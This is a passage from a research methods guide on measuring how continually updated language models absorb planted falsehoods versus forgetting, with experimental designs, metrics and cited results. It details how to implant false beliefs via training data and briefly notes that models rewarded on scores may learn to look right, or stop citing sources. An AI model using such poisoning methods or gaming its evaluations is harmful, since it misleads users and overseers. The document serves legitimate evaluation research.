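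The model forgot quickly at first, but after only 10 presentations it could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 training steps later. Sun and colleagues report that facts conflicting with common knowledge lasted for tens of thousands of further steps. The model forgot the same keywords sooner when they appeared in sensible paragraphs or in jumbled text. One presentation every 1,200 steps was enough to maintain perfect recall.

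These were heavy doses, since in most of the experiments the falsehood was one of only two examples per training step. Predicting a keyword in a familiar passage is also easier than answering a question about the passage.

The planted material also leaked into other answers, and the model began to use the number 79 for mammals' running speed. A follow-up with 1,320 texts, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), found that a keyword's probability before learning predicts how far it will leak. Testers should therefore record that probability in advance and give each falsehood a distinctive value, so that they can recognise it if it leaks.

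Slocum and colleagues found that a model applied a false claim in related tasks much more when it learned the claim from varied documents than from paraphrases of a single text. A tester should vary the wording in the stream and reserve some wordings for the questions.

### A true twin for each falsehood

A planted falsehood can change a model simply because it is one more thing to learn. To find out whether its falsity matters, the tester needs to compare it with a true claim of the same form and length, planted on the same schedule.

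Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. New South Wales police had taken legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts falsely claimed that there had been more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the false posts, on corrected versions in the same positions, or on neutral text.

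When asked about the fires, copies trained on the false posts gave a wrong number of people charged in 17 of 36 answers. Copies trained on the corrected posts did so in 18 of 36, and copies trained on neutral text in 2 of 36. Training on posts about the charges, whether false or corrected, seems to have led the model to give a number, which it then got wrong. Without the corrected posts for comparison, a tester would have attributed these errors to the falsehood.

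In *Layer of Truth*, Churina and colleagues attribute a large drop in commonsense reasoning to the false texts, but extra training explains the drop at least as well. On HellaSwag, a test that asks how everyday situations continue, their 3-billion-parameter models trained with the false texts scored 12 to 16 percentage points below the original model on average. A copy trained only on true material had lost 15 to 17 points by late in its training.

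The twin can be the correct version of the same claim in another copy's stream, as in the bushfire experiment. It can also be a true claim about a comparable subject in the same stream, so the tester doesn't have to train another copy. For invented subjects, the tester can create two similar people and toss a coin to decide which one gets the false profession. For a falsehood about a known fact, the closest match is a true update, because it also contradicts what the model learned before.

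In the 60-cycle stream described earlier, the planted falsehoods replace some of the 20 filler claims in each cycle. Four new falsehoods per cycle would be reasonable, two about known facts and two about invented subjects. One of each pair appears only once, and the other returns after 1, 3, 9 and 20 cycles, like the returning true facts. From cycle 21 onwards, falsehoods occupy 12 of the 200 places, or 6%, and the whole run includes 240 different falsehoods. Returning falsehoods that first appear after cycle 40 cannot complete the schedule, so the tester should analyse them separately.

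Falsehoods about invented subjects can be matched with new facts already in the stream. Falsehoods about known facts can be matched with the true updates, but one update per cycle must then be repeated on the same schedule, which takes up another four filler places in both arms. This design varies repetition within a single stream. To vary the overall share of falsehoods, the tester needs an extra planted arm for each level, perhaps one at 1% as well as the one at 6%.

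### Are planted falsehoods like natural errors?

One possible objection is that planted falsehoods are too uniform. Each one is usually a single false statement, and all its repetitions agree. Natural errors take many forms and are often mixed with true details, and different pages may get the same fact wrong in different ways.

Models probably favour the truth less when the errors in their training data are consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give each solution half the probability. When the errors varied at random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the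 share was 48.8%, so the model had no preference for the truth.

Another false rule lost out slightly to the correct solutions, and the models were tiny ones learning arithmetic and algebra. Still, the result suggests that a consistently repeated falsehood is a better stand-in for a popular myth than for scattered typing errors. A tester can cover both by giving some planted falsehoods the same wrong value each time and others a new wrong value at each mention.

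The bushfire experiment answers the objection more directly, because people really posted those claims. After training on the false posts, the model asserted in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson. It did so in 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson. However, the experiment tested only one story on one small model, and the count ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across the three copies trained on the false posts.

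The experiment also showed how a natural falsehood can change as the model learns it. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the original figure, 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers. Tian and Rizoiu then wrote passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but used the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false arrest claims in 58.3% of answers. Passages that gave 183 but described the people as charged led to none.

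Some planted falsehoods should have several parts, and the tester should log and score each part separately. Absorption rates are most useful for comparing systems, doses or types of claim. They don't show how many natural errors a system in use has absorbed, because nobody knows how many it was exposed to.

### Containing a test copy

A planted arm is a deliberately misinformed model, so it must never answer real users. It is easy to remove in the set-up used by Metales and Grabenheinrich, who froze the original weights, trained only an adapter and could restore the adapter's earlier state after an update. A system that keeps notes needs its own copy of the note store, because other systems could pick up the falsehoods from a shared one. In a closed-loop test, the system should deal only with simulated users and saved copies of web pages, and should not be able to send messages or publish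 anything. Its answers, notes and saved weights should also stay out of later training data.

When the test ends, the tester should discard the copy of the model that was taught the falsehoods instead of trying to remove them with more training. Tian and Rizoiu taught small models false capitals and then trained them for 2,048 more updates on text that left out the affected countries. The number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

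In another of their experiments, training on the true capitals restored the models' correct answers to direct questions. But the models then scored 10.8% in a guessing game that depends on the same knowledge, where chance would give 12.5%. Clean copies given the same retraining scored 88.4%.

A false drug dose could hurt someone if it spread beyond the experiment, so a claim such as the wrong sport for an invented person is safer to plant. Tian and Rizoiu ran their experiments on local research models, made sure that none of the claims they injected referred to a real person, and labelled an invented claim about a real place as fabricated wherever the materials appear. In a stream with planted falsehoods, that label belongs in the log and the file name, not in the text the model learns from. Otherwise the model might learn that the claim is fabricated, and the test would no longer measure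 whether it absorbs an unmarked falsehood.

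## Tracking what the model believes against a held-out reference

To see how planted falsehoods affect the model's answers, the tester needs a reference set of questions with verified, dated answers, kept out of everything the system learns from. The clean arm, the planted arm and the frozen copy all answer these questions before the run and at intervals during it.

### Choosing facts the starting model knows

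The starting model should reliably answer each reference question correctly, because one correct answer can be luck. Suppose a model gives the right year for the Velden Bridge 70% of the time. If it passes a single screening question, it still has a 30% chance of failing the next test, even though it hasn't changed. A set full of such facts would show a false drop in accuracy, unrelated to learning. The tester can avoid most of this by asking each question several times in different wordings and keeping only the facts the model always gets right. Any of this false drop that remains will also appear in the frozen copy.

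Even perfectly consistent answers can be a misleading sign of what a model believes. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that models which answered a question the same way every time could quickly stop doing so when the prompt contained mildly distracting text. Answers were more stable when the model also answered related questions coherently. For example, a model that dates the bridge to 1931 should also deny that soldiers crossed it in 1916. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) instead screens by probability, using only the 12 of 20 recent events for which the starting model gave the true outcome a much higher probability than a false one.

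Such strict screening leaves mostly well-known facts. A smaller group of facts that the model usually but not always gets right is also worth keeping and scoring separately, since less reliable knowledge may behave differently.

Each question also needs a single right answer, as in WikiBigEdit. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excluded relations such as "has child" for this reason and checked its facts against Wikidata. Wikidata has errors too, so any fact the tester plans to falsify is worth checking against a second source.

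### Three rings around each falsehood

For each planted falsehood, the tester writes three kinds of questions. The target question is about the falsified fact itself, such as the year the bridge opened. Neighbouring questions are about the same person, place or thing, or about something that would follow from the falsehood, such as whether the bridge is older than the one built downstream in 1922. Unrelated questions have no connection with the falsehood.

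*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why all three are necessary. It describes training two Llama models on documents containing false claims, then using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how true each model rated various statements. After training on false baking instructions, the 3-billion-parameter model's rating of the target claim rose by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ratings of the claim's consequences rose by 0.27. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the target's rating rose by 0.38 and the consequences' ratings barely changed. The smaller model's ratings of unrelated statements also shifted, so some of the apparent spread from the target claim to its consequences may have been general drift.

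Training a model on a few false claims can do large damage to its other abilities. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model on five false claims raised its belief in them from 9.8 to 92.8 out of 100. Its score for telling real things from made-up ones fell from 87.3 to 67.4, and its score for general capability and tool use fell from 78.9 to 63.6. A tester who asked only about the five claims would have missed both drops.

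The 60-cycle stream contains 120 planted falsehoods about known facts. The reference set has 1,100 questions, covering those 120 facts, four neighbours of each, and a shared pool of 500 unrelated facts. Asking them all before the run and after every fifth cycle requires 14,300 answers per arm, less than a sixth of the number already planned for the stream's own facts.

Falsehoods about invented people need a different baseline because the starting model knows nothing about those people. The neighbours of each falsehood are the true facts the stream taught about the same person, and each fact counts only from the first cycle in which the model gets it right.

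### How a reference set leaks

A self-updating system can learn from being tested. The question "Did the Velden Bridge open in 1931 or 1913?" gives the system both years, and it may save a note about them. If the testing software replies "correct", the system also learns the answer. *Continual Learning Bench* deliberately uses this kind of learning. Its tasks share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase, which a system can discover as it works through them. This is appropriate for a benchmark that measures improvement, but it would make a reference set unusable.

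The main remedy is to copy the system at the end of a cycle, switch off writing in the copy, ask the questions and delete the copy. Any background process that compiles memories from old chats has to be switched off too, as does any log that feeds later training. Comparing the copy's notes and weights before and after the session will reveal any write that still happened. The answer key also has to stay out of every folder and website the system can search.

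People can also leak the test, since a developer who sees the same 1,100 questions every few weeks may adjust the system until it does well on them. Replacing questions regularly makes this harder. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark with an automatic pipeline that can generate new questions from news, changes to open-source software and simulated users' histories.

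But replacing every question would make it impossible to see which answers changed. Zhang and colleagues used the same wording before and after each update so that they could not mistake the effect of a new phrasing for damage. A reasonable compromise is to keep a fixed core of questions and replace the rest at each session. The frozen copy also answers the new questions, which provides a baseline for them.

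The tester should also seal about a fifth of the questions, chosen at random from all three rings, and use them only before the run and after the last cycle. If accuracy on the fixed core stays at 96% while accuracy on the sealed questions falls from 96% to 88%, the core has probably leaked.

### Five ways to ask about one bridge

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Did the Velden Bridge open in 1931 or 1913?" | The options can give the answer away |
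| Free answer | "When did the Velden Bridge open?" | Someone has to grade the reply |
| Paraphrase | "In what year did the Velden Bridge first carry traffic?" | Rewording can change the meaning |
| Further step | "Was the Velden Bridge standing when the First World War began?" | The model may know the year and fail at the reasoning |
| Belief margin | Compare the probabilities of "1931" and "1913" | It considers only two answers |

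Forced choice is easy to score, but *Judging by the Cover* (2026) warns that details such as an option's length or opening words can reveal which one is true. Using two years in the same format as the options avoids most of that problem, and the tester should present them in both orders. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) notes that language models often verify facts more reliably than they generate them, so a model could pick 1931 from a list and still write 1913 when given no options.

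Paraphrases are also needed, because the systems Metales and Grabenheinrich tested often no longer gave the learned answer when the question was reworded.

The free answer should be the primary measure because it is what a user receives. Graders should record whether each reply gives the true answer, the planted falsehood, both, some other error or no answer.

Replies that give both the true and the false value are common enough to change a result. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models that answered from a shared note store. When the store held one false note and nothing to contradict it, the models stated it as true 97–99% of the time. When the store also held a true note, only 15% of 160 answers gave the false value alone, but another 46 (29%) gave both. When both kinds of answer are counted, the false value appeared in 16%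 to 60% of answers, depending on the model. A tester has to decide how to count replies that give both values before seeing the results.

### Calculating the belief margin

To compare answers of different lengths, the tester can divide each log-probability in the belief margin by the number of tokens in the answer. For a true answer with *n* tokens and a false answer with *m* tokens, the formula is:

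margin = (log-probability of the true answer ÷ *n*) − (log-probability of the false answer ÷ *m*)

A positive margin means that the model prefers the truth. In this invented example, each year takes two tokens:

| Cycle | Probability of "1931" | Probability of "1913" | Margin | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.24 | 1931 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 1931 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 1931 |
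| 30 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 1931 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.47 | −0.15 | 1913 |

An accuracy score would show no change for 30 cycles, by which time the margin has lost more than nine-tenths of its value. (The starting margin is half the 2.5 given for the same probabilities earlier, because the formula divides by two tokens.)

Something similar happens in real models. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on false capitals, then sorted the facts by whether the model still preferred the true capital. The average margin in favor of the true capital fell from 18.4 to 0.15 for the facts where it did, and from 16.4 to −0.30 for the rest. The drops were nearly the same size, although the average preference reversed only in the second group.

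Churina and colleagues saw sudden flips, so it would be a mistake to predict the date of the flip by extending the line in the table.

Dividing by length can also bias the comparison towards longer answers. Churina and colleagues sum the token log-probabilities, which tends to penalise longer answers, while Tian and Rizoiu average them. Suppose the true answer is "Oslo", one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and the false one is "Kristiansand", four tokens that total −3.2. Oslo scores higher by 1.2 when the log-probabilities are summed, but Kristiansand scores higher by 1.2 when they are averaged, because the end of a long name is easy to predict from its beginning. Neither method is right in general, so it is best to choose false answers with as many tokens as the true ones.

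The margin also doesn't detect a shift to a third answer. Both years could become improbable while 1928 becomes the model's most likely answer, so the tester should record the two probabilities as well as their difference.

A model may write a false answer even when it scores the true one comfortably higher. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found replies that asserted the false capital although the true one had the higher score. They found no replies that asserted the true capital when the false one scored higher. A negative margin was therefore a dependable sign of trouble in those runs, but the reply could still be false when the margin was positive. The margin works best as an early warning alongside the free answers.

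### How far errors spread

Zhang and colleagues measured how much teaching a model a false fact damages its knowledge of neighbouring facts. They built a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, in which two facts are one link apart if they share an entity. They then taught a model a false fact, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, using 150 question-answer pairs mixed with 500 others meant to protect unrelated knowledge. They sampled up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links away and kept those the model had recalled correctly before the update.

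The flip rate is the share of these facts that the model gets wrong afterwards. If it knew 25 facts two links away and now gets 10 of them wrong, the flip rate at that distance is 40%.

Across about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a neighbour, the overall flip rate was 36%. It ranged from 21% for Gemma-4-31B to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B. In a separate comparison that used Qwen3.5-9B without any protective method, the rate declined only slowly with distance:

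| Links from the updated fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 93.9% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 74.6% |

These rates are too high for spread alone to explain. If one false capital made a model lose three-quarters of what it knew five links away, the model would be close to useless. Zhang and colleagues included a fixed set of 50 unrelated questions to check for general damage, but they report no score for it. Another of their experiments suggests that the damage was general. They taught Qwen3.5-9B 100 false facts from CounterFact, and it lost 89.9% of the facts they tested that had no entity in common with the false ones. Their grading may also have inflated the rates, because it required an exact match with an accepted name, so a correct answer in a full sentence would fail.

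Their main finding is better supported because it rests on comparing facts with one another after the same kind of update. In all four models, facts flipped more often when many other facts shared their answer, as with "United States". Similar names explained little of the pattern. A tester should therefore choose neighbouring and unrelated facts whose answers are about equally common, or the comparison between the two groups will partly measure how common the answers are.

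With matched rings and two arms, the tester can subtract the general damage. Suppose 12% of neighbouring facts flip in the planted arm and 5% in the clean arm, while unrelated facts flip at 4% and 3%. The estimated spread is then (12 − 5) − (4 − 3), or 6 percentage points. The tester can also check the content of the wrong answers, because spread from the 1913 date should produce claims that fit an early bridge, and general damage should not make those claims more likely than other errors.

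### From an answer to a decision

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a learned falsehood affects decisions that depend on it. In their game, Guess the Capital, a board shows eight cities, including a country's true capital and the false one from training. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so only the model's answers can change the choice.

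After heavy training on the falsehoods, eight models preferred the false capital on 95.8–100% of direct tests. In the game, the rule picked the false capital on only 2.7–21.3% of boards. That was 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than for copies trained on the true capitals.

This result understates the effect of the falsehoods, because the rule can tolerate any single wrong answer. The share of boards on which Gemma-2-9B chose the true capital also fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and on most of the boards it lost, it chose a city that no training text had named as that country's capital. If some answers are based on the true capital and others on the false one, together they can point to a third city.

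The direct test also missed damage. After a lighter dose, the 0.5-billion-parameter model still preferred the true capital on this test in 15 of 33 cases, yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

The bushfire models showed the same problem with a numerical question. Tian and Rizoiu asked them how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure was 24, so exceeding either threshold was a wrong decision. Between two points in training, the models trained on false posts went from giving the planted figure of 183 in 22 of 48 replies to giving it in 3, but their wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Many replies had changed to 133, which still exceeded both thresholds. Wrong decisions also rose after training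 on neutral text, from 55 to 68, so the false posts were not the only cause.

Learned falsehoods can therefore affect a model's decisions, but its answers to direct questions are a poor guide to how often this happens. Each session also needs some questions that require the model to reason a step beyond the learned fact, and these should be scored separately.

### Using a fact or only reciting it

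A system can also fail further-step questions because it never learned to use new facts of any kind. ImprintBench checks for this with six types of question, which test whether a system has acquired a fact, replaced an outdated one, understood an indirect reference, combined new knowledge with old, brought up a relevant fact without being asked, and recognised what it doesn't know. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* reports systematic failures both in systems that retrieve new information and in systems that train on it.

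A low rate of false decisions is ambiguous. A system that can recite "1913" but never applies it may have resisted the falsehood, or it may be equally bad at applying true facts. A tester can distinguish the two by asking the same types of question about the falsehood's true counterpart.

Slocum and colleagues developed a broader set of tests for what they call belief depth. They first check whether a model uses an implanted claim in related work. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Next they challenge the claim by telling the model that its training included something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they use probes to check whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

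The results depended on how the model acquired the claim. Models that received it in a prompt used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Claims inserted by directly editing a few weights rarely carried over to related tasks. Claims learned from training documents held up better, as described earlier, and longer reasoning did not consistently weaken them. Shifts in opinion may be shallower. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, documents about subjects such as factory farming changed a model's answers to direct questions but not its behaviour in later tasks.

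A note store resembles the prompt condition, so a model may drop an error in its notes more easily when challenged than an error in its weights. Notes should still be tested as much as weights, because few users will challenge a date the model gives them.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) distinguishes between using a false fact while citing its source and using it without citing the source. When the original 8-billion-parameter model accepted a false fact in its prompt, it almost always said where the fact came from. The model was then trained on documents about 10,000 other false facts, each with its fact in the prompt. After this training, it acted on false facts it had not seen in training without citing the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. A grader should also record whether the model cites its source, because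 an answer like "my notes say 1913" gives the user something to check, unlike "it opened in 1913".

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, and warned that this made the measure harder to trust. Similarly, if developers use scores on a reference set to train the system, a better score may only mean that the system has learned to look right.

Probes also can't show conclusively what a model believes. Slocum and colleagues trained one to detect implanted falsehoods, and it caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones. They also caution that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. Internal readings are worth collecting when the tester has access to the weights, but they shouldn't take precedence over the model's answers.

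### Checking the grader

With tens of thousands of free-text answers, most of the grading has to be automatic. The simplest method searches each reply for the right or wrong value. It fails when a reply contains both, as in "not 1913, as is often claimed, but 1931". Tian and Rizoiu rejected it because one reply can name the right and the wrong capital. A language model can judge the whole reply instead, but some replies are ambiguous to any reader. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes models that respond to false statements by mixing praise or confirmation with indirect disagreement.

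Discarding ambiguous replies, as Slocum and colleagues did, can distort a trend. When asked about claims concerning recent events, their model declined to answer about 50% of the time before training and 20% after, and the reported scores cover only replies that gave an answer. In a long run, a system that gradually became more willing to guess could show a steady score while making more false claims. The total should therefore include all replies, even ambiguous ones.

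Small grading errors matter most when absorbed errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers really assert a planted falsehood, and the grader detects 90% of such answers but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will report about 38 cases, of which 18 are real. If the tester knows both error rates, the true share can be estimated:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

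Here that gives (0.038 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 2%, which is correct.

To find the grader's error rates, people have to label a random sample of replies without knowing which arm or cycle each came from. The sample should include plenty of replies that the grader passed, or the falsehoods it missed won't be counted. It should also cover both arms and several points in the run, because the grader may make more mistakes on the planted arm's more unusual answers.

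Two people should label each reply, because some categories are much clearer than others. Tian and Rizoiu's annotators agreed on 656 of 660 answers about capitals. They also agreed on whether each of 240 bushfire texts asserted arrests for arson, but they agreed on only 126 of those texts when judging whether each was responsive to the question, so Tian and Rizoiu reported no results that depended on that label.

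The grader should work from the dated answer key rather than its own knowledge, and it must not be the system under test, which may have learned the same falsehood. It also has to stay the same for the whole run. If its supplier releases a new version in cycle 35, the tester should regrade all the earlier answers with that version, because otherwise a stricter grader could make the system appear to have become less accurate.

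## Separating absorbed errors from forgetting

Suppose the model in the planted arm correctly dates the Velden Bridge to 1931 before the run, sees the false year 1913 during it, and gets the year wrong after 40 cycles. An accuracy score drops by one answer whether the model learned the planted year or later training disturbed what it knew. If the model answers 1913, it has probably absorbed the falsehood, but it might have forgotten the true year first and then picked up the only one it had seen since. If it answers 1940, it has probably forgotten the true year, although the falsehood may have weakened the correct answer. To separate these cases, the tester has to find out what would have happened to the same fact without the falsehood.

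### Three copies on one schedule

The clean and planted arms start from the same model and receive their documents in the same order, with the same number of training steps, learning rate and random seed. The frozen copy is never updated, but it answers the same questions after the same cycles. Its errors are the ones that occur without any learning, for instance because the model is inconsistent or the world has changed. The clean arm's errors also reflect the effect of updating, and the planted arm's reflect both updating and the falsehoods.

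The clean arm receives a neutral claim of equal length wherever the planted arm receives a falsehood. The tester could instead give the clean arm the correct version, as Tian and Rizoiu did with the bushfire posts. That comparison shows the effect of a claim being false, but it is the wrong baseline for forgetting, because each correct statement rehearses the fact. A clean arm that was repeatedly given the bridge's correct opening year, 1931, would forget it less often than an ordinary system, which would make the falsehoods look more damaging than they are.

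The choice of neutral text can greatly change the result. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compared several kinds. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model's average ratings of plainly true and plainly false statements differed by 0.88. Training on false facts narrowed the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Travel-booking dialogues and assistant conversations left it almost unchanged, but maths problems narrowed it to 0.75. A tester would therefore attribute almost all of the loss to the false facts if the neutral text were the dialogues, but very little of it if the neutral text were the maths problems.

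The answers in the neutral text can also affect which facts a model forgets. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on two sets of invented biographies, and then on new people only. When the new answers overlapped with those of both old sets, recall of both declined slowly. When they overlapped with only one set, recall of the other collapsed, partly recovered although none of its facts reappeared, and then declined slowly. If the false claims in one arm all gave years and the neutral claims in the other all gave cities, the models in the two arms could therefore forget different facts for reasons unrelated to falsity.

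Text that resembles a model's original training data can also work as rehearsal. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing in such text greatly reduces forgetting, even when the model itself generates the text. Most of those experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, but the results are still a reason not to fill the clean arm's places with ordinary encyclopedia text.

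A good neutral counterpart to "The Velden Bridge opened in 1913" would be "The Orlen Bridge opened in 1913", about an invented bridge that no question covers. It should appear in the same cycles as the Velden sentence and in as many different wordings. If the clean arm also starts dating the Velden Bridge to 1913, repeated exposure to that year is enough to explain the answer.

### Sorting the lost answers

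The flip rate counts lost answers but does not show what replaced them. The tester therefore labels each lost answer by what replaced it: the planted value (1913), an outdated value (a toll of two euros after the rise to three), another wrong value (1940), or no answer. The tester uses the same labels for both arms and the frozen copy. A planted value should never have been correct in the past, because it could then also count as outdated.

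In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers in a similar way. They collected dated Wikidata histories for 1,342 facts about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns something. When they asked Llama-2 who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, whose term had ended before the model's training data did. They label such answers "stale recall". They label an answer "confabulation" if the fact has changed since the training data ended and the answer matches nobody in the history.

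They caution that a missing entry in Wikidata or an unrecognised spelling can also leave an answer unmatched. The "other wrong value" group in a long run will have the same problem, and it may also contain falsehoods that changed as the model learned them, such as the 133 charges that bushfire models reported instead of 183. Someone should read a sample of that group before treating it as a count of forgotten facts.

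A tester with access to the weights may be able to use a model's internal activity to identify outdated answers. Elbadry and colleagues trained probes to distinguish stale recall from confabulation. Given a random example of each, the probes ranked the pair correctly 89–99% of the time across six models. Those models had fixed weights, though, so a tester would have to check that a probe still worked after each round of updates.

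### A worked example with 1,000 facts

The numbers in this example are invented. The starting model reliably knows 1,000 facts, and the tester randomly chooses 200 of them as targets for planted falsehoods. These are the errors after the last cycle:

| Copy | Errors on 200 targeted facts | Errors on 800 other facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Clean arm | 12 | 48 | 60 |
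| Planted arm | 130 | 60 | 190 |

The planted arm made 180 more errors than the frozen copy. They divide as follows:

- 50 come from updating at all, since the clean arm made 60 errors and the frozen copy 10.
- 118 are extra errors on targeted facts, since the planted arm made 130 and the clean arm 12.
- 12 are extra errors on facts that the stream never misstated, since the planted arm made 60 and the clean arm 48. This is the estimate of spread.

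Without the clean arm, a tester would have blamed the falsehoods for all 180. The clean arm lost 6% of the targets and 6% of the other facts, as one would expect if the targets were no easier to forget.

Of the planted arm's 130 errors on targeted facts, 115 were labeled as the planted value and 15 as an outdated value, another wrong value or no answer. The clean arm lost 12 targeted facts, which is close to 15, so the falsehoods seem to have caused errors mostly by supplying a specific wrong answer rather than by making the model vague.

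The estimate of spread is much less certain than the estimate for targeted facts. If we treat the two arms' counts as independent samples, the difference of 12 for spread has a standard error of about 10, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference of 118 for targeted facts has a standard error below 8.

### What subtraction leaves unclear

Subtracting the arms assumes that forgetting and absorption add up, which may not be true. Suppose the planted arm gives the planted value for 9 of the 12 targeted facts that the clean arm lost. In those 9 cases, the model would probably have lost the right answer anyway, and the falsehood only determined what replaced it. In the other 106 of the 115 cases, the falsehood seems to have replaced a right answer that the model would otherwise have kept. The totals would be the same without this overlap, so the tester has to compare the arms fact by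 fact.

The order of events can help separate the two. If the clean arm loses the bridge's date in cycle 18, the falsehood enters training in cycle 25, and the planted arm first answers 1913 in cycle 26, the planted arm probably forgot the date before it absorbed the error. But the arms won't lose exactly the same facts, because a small difference in training can change a weakly held answer, so the planted arm's own answers before cycle 25 are better evidence.

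A system can also forget a falsehood after absorbing it. It might answer 1913 in cycle 30 and 1940 in cycle 60, and the final test would label the error "other wrong value". Two figures are therefore useful: the share of falsehoods that the system asserted at any test and the share it still asserts at the end.

The planted falsehoods could also have caused the 12 extra errors on other facts by making the model forget more, even if it drew no conclusions from them. Clemente and colleagues found that contradictory updates damaged unrelated knowledge. Checking whether the wrong answers fit the false claims, as described earlier, helps to distinguish such damage from spread.

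### Twenty writes to a Qwen3 model

O'Neill and colleagues, in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, examined what happens to learned facts when nothing later contradicts them. They wrote invented facts into Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, including that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C. They trained an adapter on each fact for 192 steps and merged it into the model before starting on the next fact. After 20 facts they tested all the earlier ones, and they repeated the whole sequence three times.

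Some questions asked the model to apply a fact (how would you liquefy solid Zorvathine?) or combine it with general knowledge (could a Zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen?), not just recite it. Before training, the model got almost all of the questions wrong.

The final model answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts when each write repeated a single statement of the fact, and 46% when each write used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers and worked implications. The model trained on single statements had answered 65% of the questions before the later writes arrived, so it had learned facts that it later lost. Using only 24 training steps per fact raised its final score to just 6%, so heavy training does not fully explain the loss. Varied examples slowed the loss but did not stop it. In a separate run of 100 writes, accuracy on earlier facts levelled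 off at 25–28%.

In this comparison, the earlier and later facts always came in the same form, so it could not show which of the two mattered. O'Neill and colleagues therefore mixed the forms in another experiment with 24 facts and ten later writes. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly right after learning the fact, whichever form it came in:

| How the model learned the fact | Still correct after single-statement writes | Still correct after varied writes |
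|---|---|---|
| Single statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The form of the later writes made an average difference of 37.6 percentage points, while the form of the original fact made almost none. So if the planted falsehoods are repeated one-line statements and the clean arm's neutral claims vary in wording, the planted arm will probably forget more even if falsity has no effect.

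A forgotten fact can also be mislabeled as an absorbed error, because the wrong answer may contain material from the stream. In the single-statement condition, 225 of 327 wrong answers about completely forgotten facts (69%) contained something from a fact the model had learned later. Asked about one invented substance, the model might describe another. These count as forgetting because the false claim itself never appeared in training. A tester should therefore compare every answer in the "other wrong value" group with the rest of the log. Giving each planted falsehood a distinctive value also helps, since a model that confuses two bridges could otherwise appear to have absorbed a claim about each.

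These results all come from one family of models, using invented facts and a small number of writes. The updating was also much harsher than in the 60-cycle stream, because the model trained on one fact at a time without repeating earlier ones.

### Testing a single lost fact

Comparing the arms gives an estimate of how many facts each process affects. For an individual fact, a tester can look for signs that the model still retains the old answer.

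The tester can supply the fact in the prompt, for example by giving the model the sentence "The Velden Bridge opened in 1931" and asking whether the bridge was standing in 1916. A correct answer shows that the model can still use the fact when given it, but not that the fact survives in the weights, because a model that had never learned it could also answer correctly. A wrong answer may mean that a learned falsehood is overriding the prompt or that the model has become worse at using prompts in general. Repeating the test with an invented subject helps to distinguish these two causes, because the model has learned no falsehoods about it.

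O'Neill and colleagues ran this check after 20 writes by putting the written facts back into the prompt. The model trained on varied examples answered 77% of the questions that required it to apply or combine those facts. The model trained on single statements answered 14%, and only 8% when the prompt contained new facts. It had lost much more than the earlier facts, so the gap between 1% and 46% partly reflects general damage. The better model had also deteriorated. Its accuracy with new facts in the prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%, and its average on general benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

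**Inspect the log-probability.** A model may fail every question about a fact and still find the sentence that states it far more probable than it did before learning it. O'Neill and colleagues measured how much of that gain survived:

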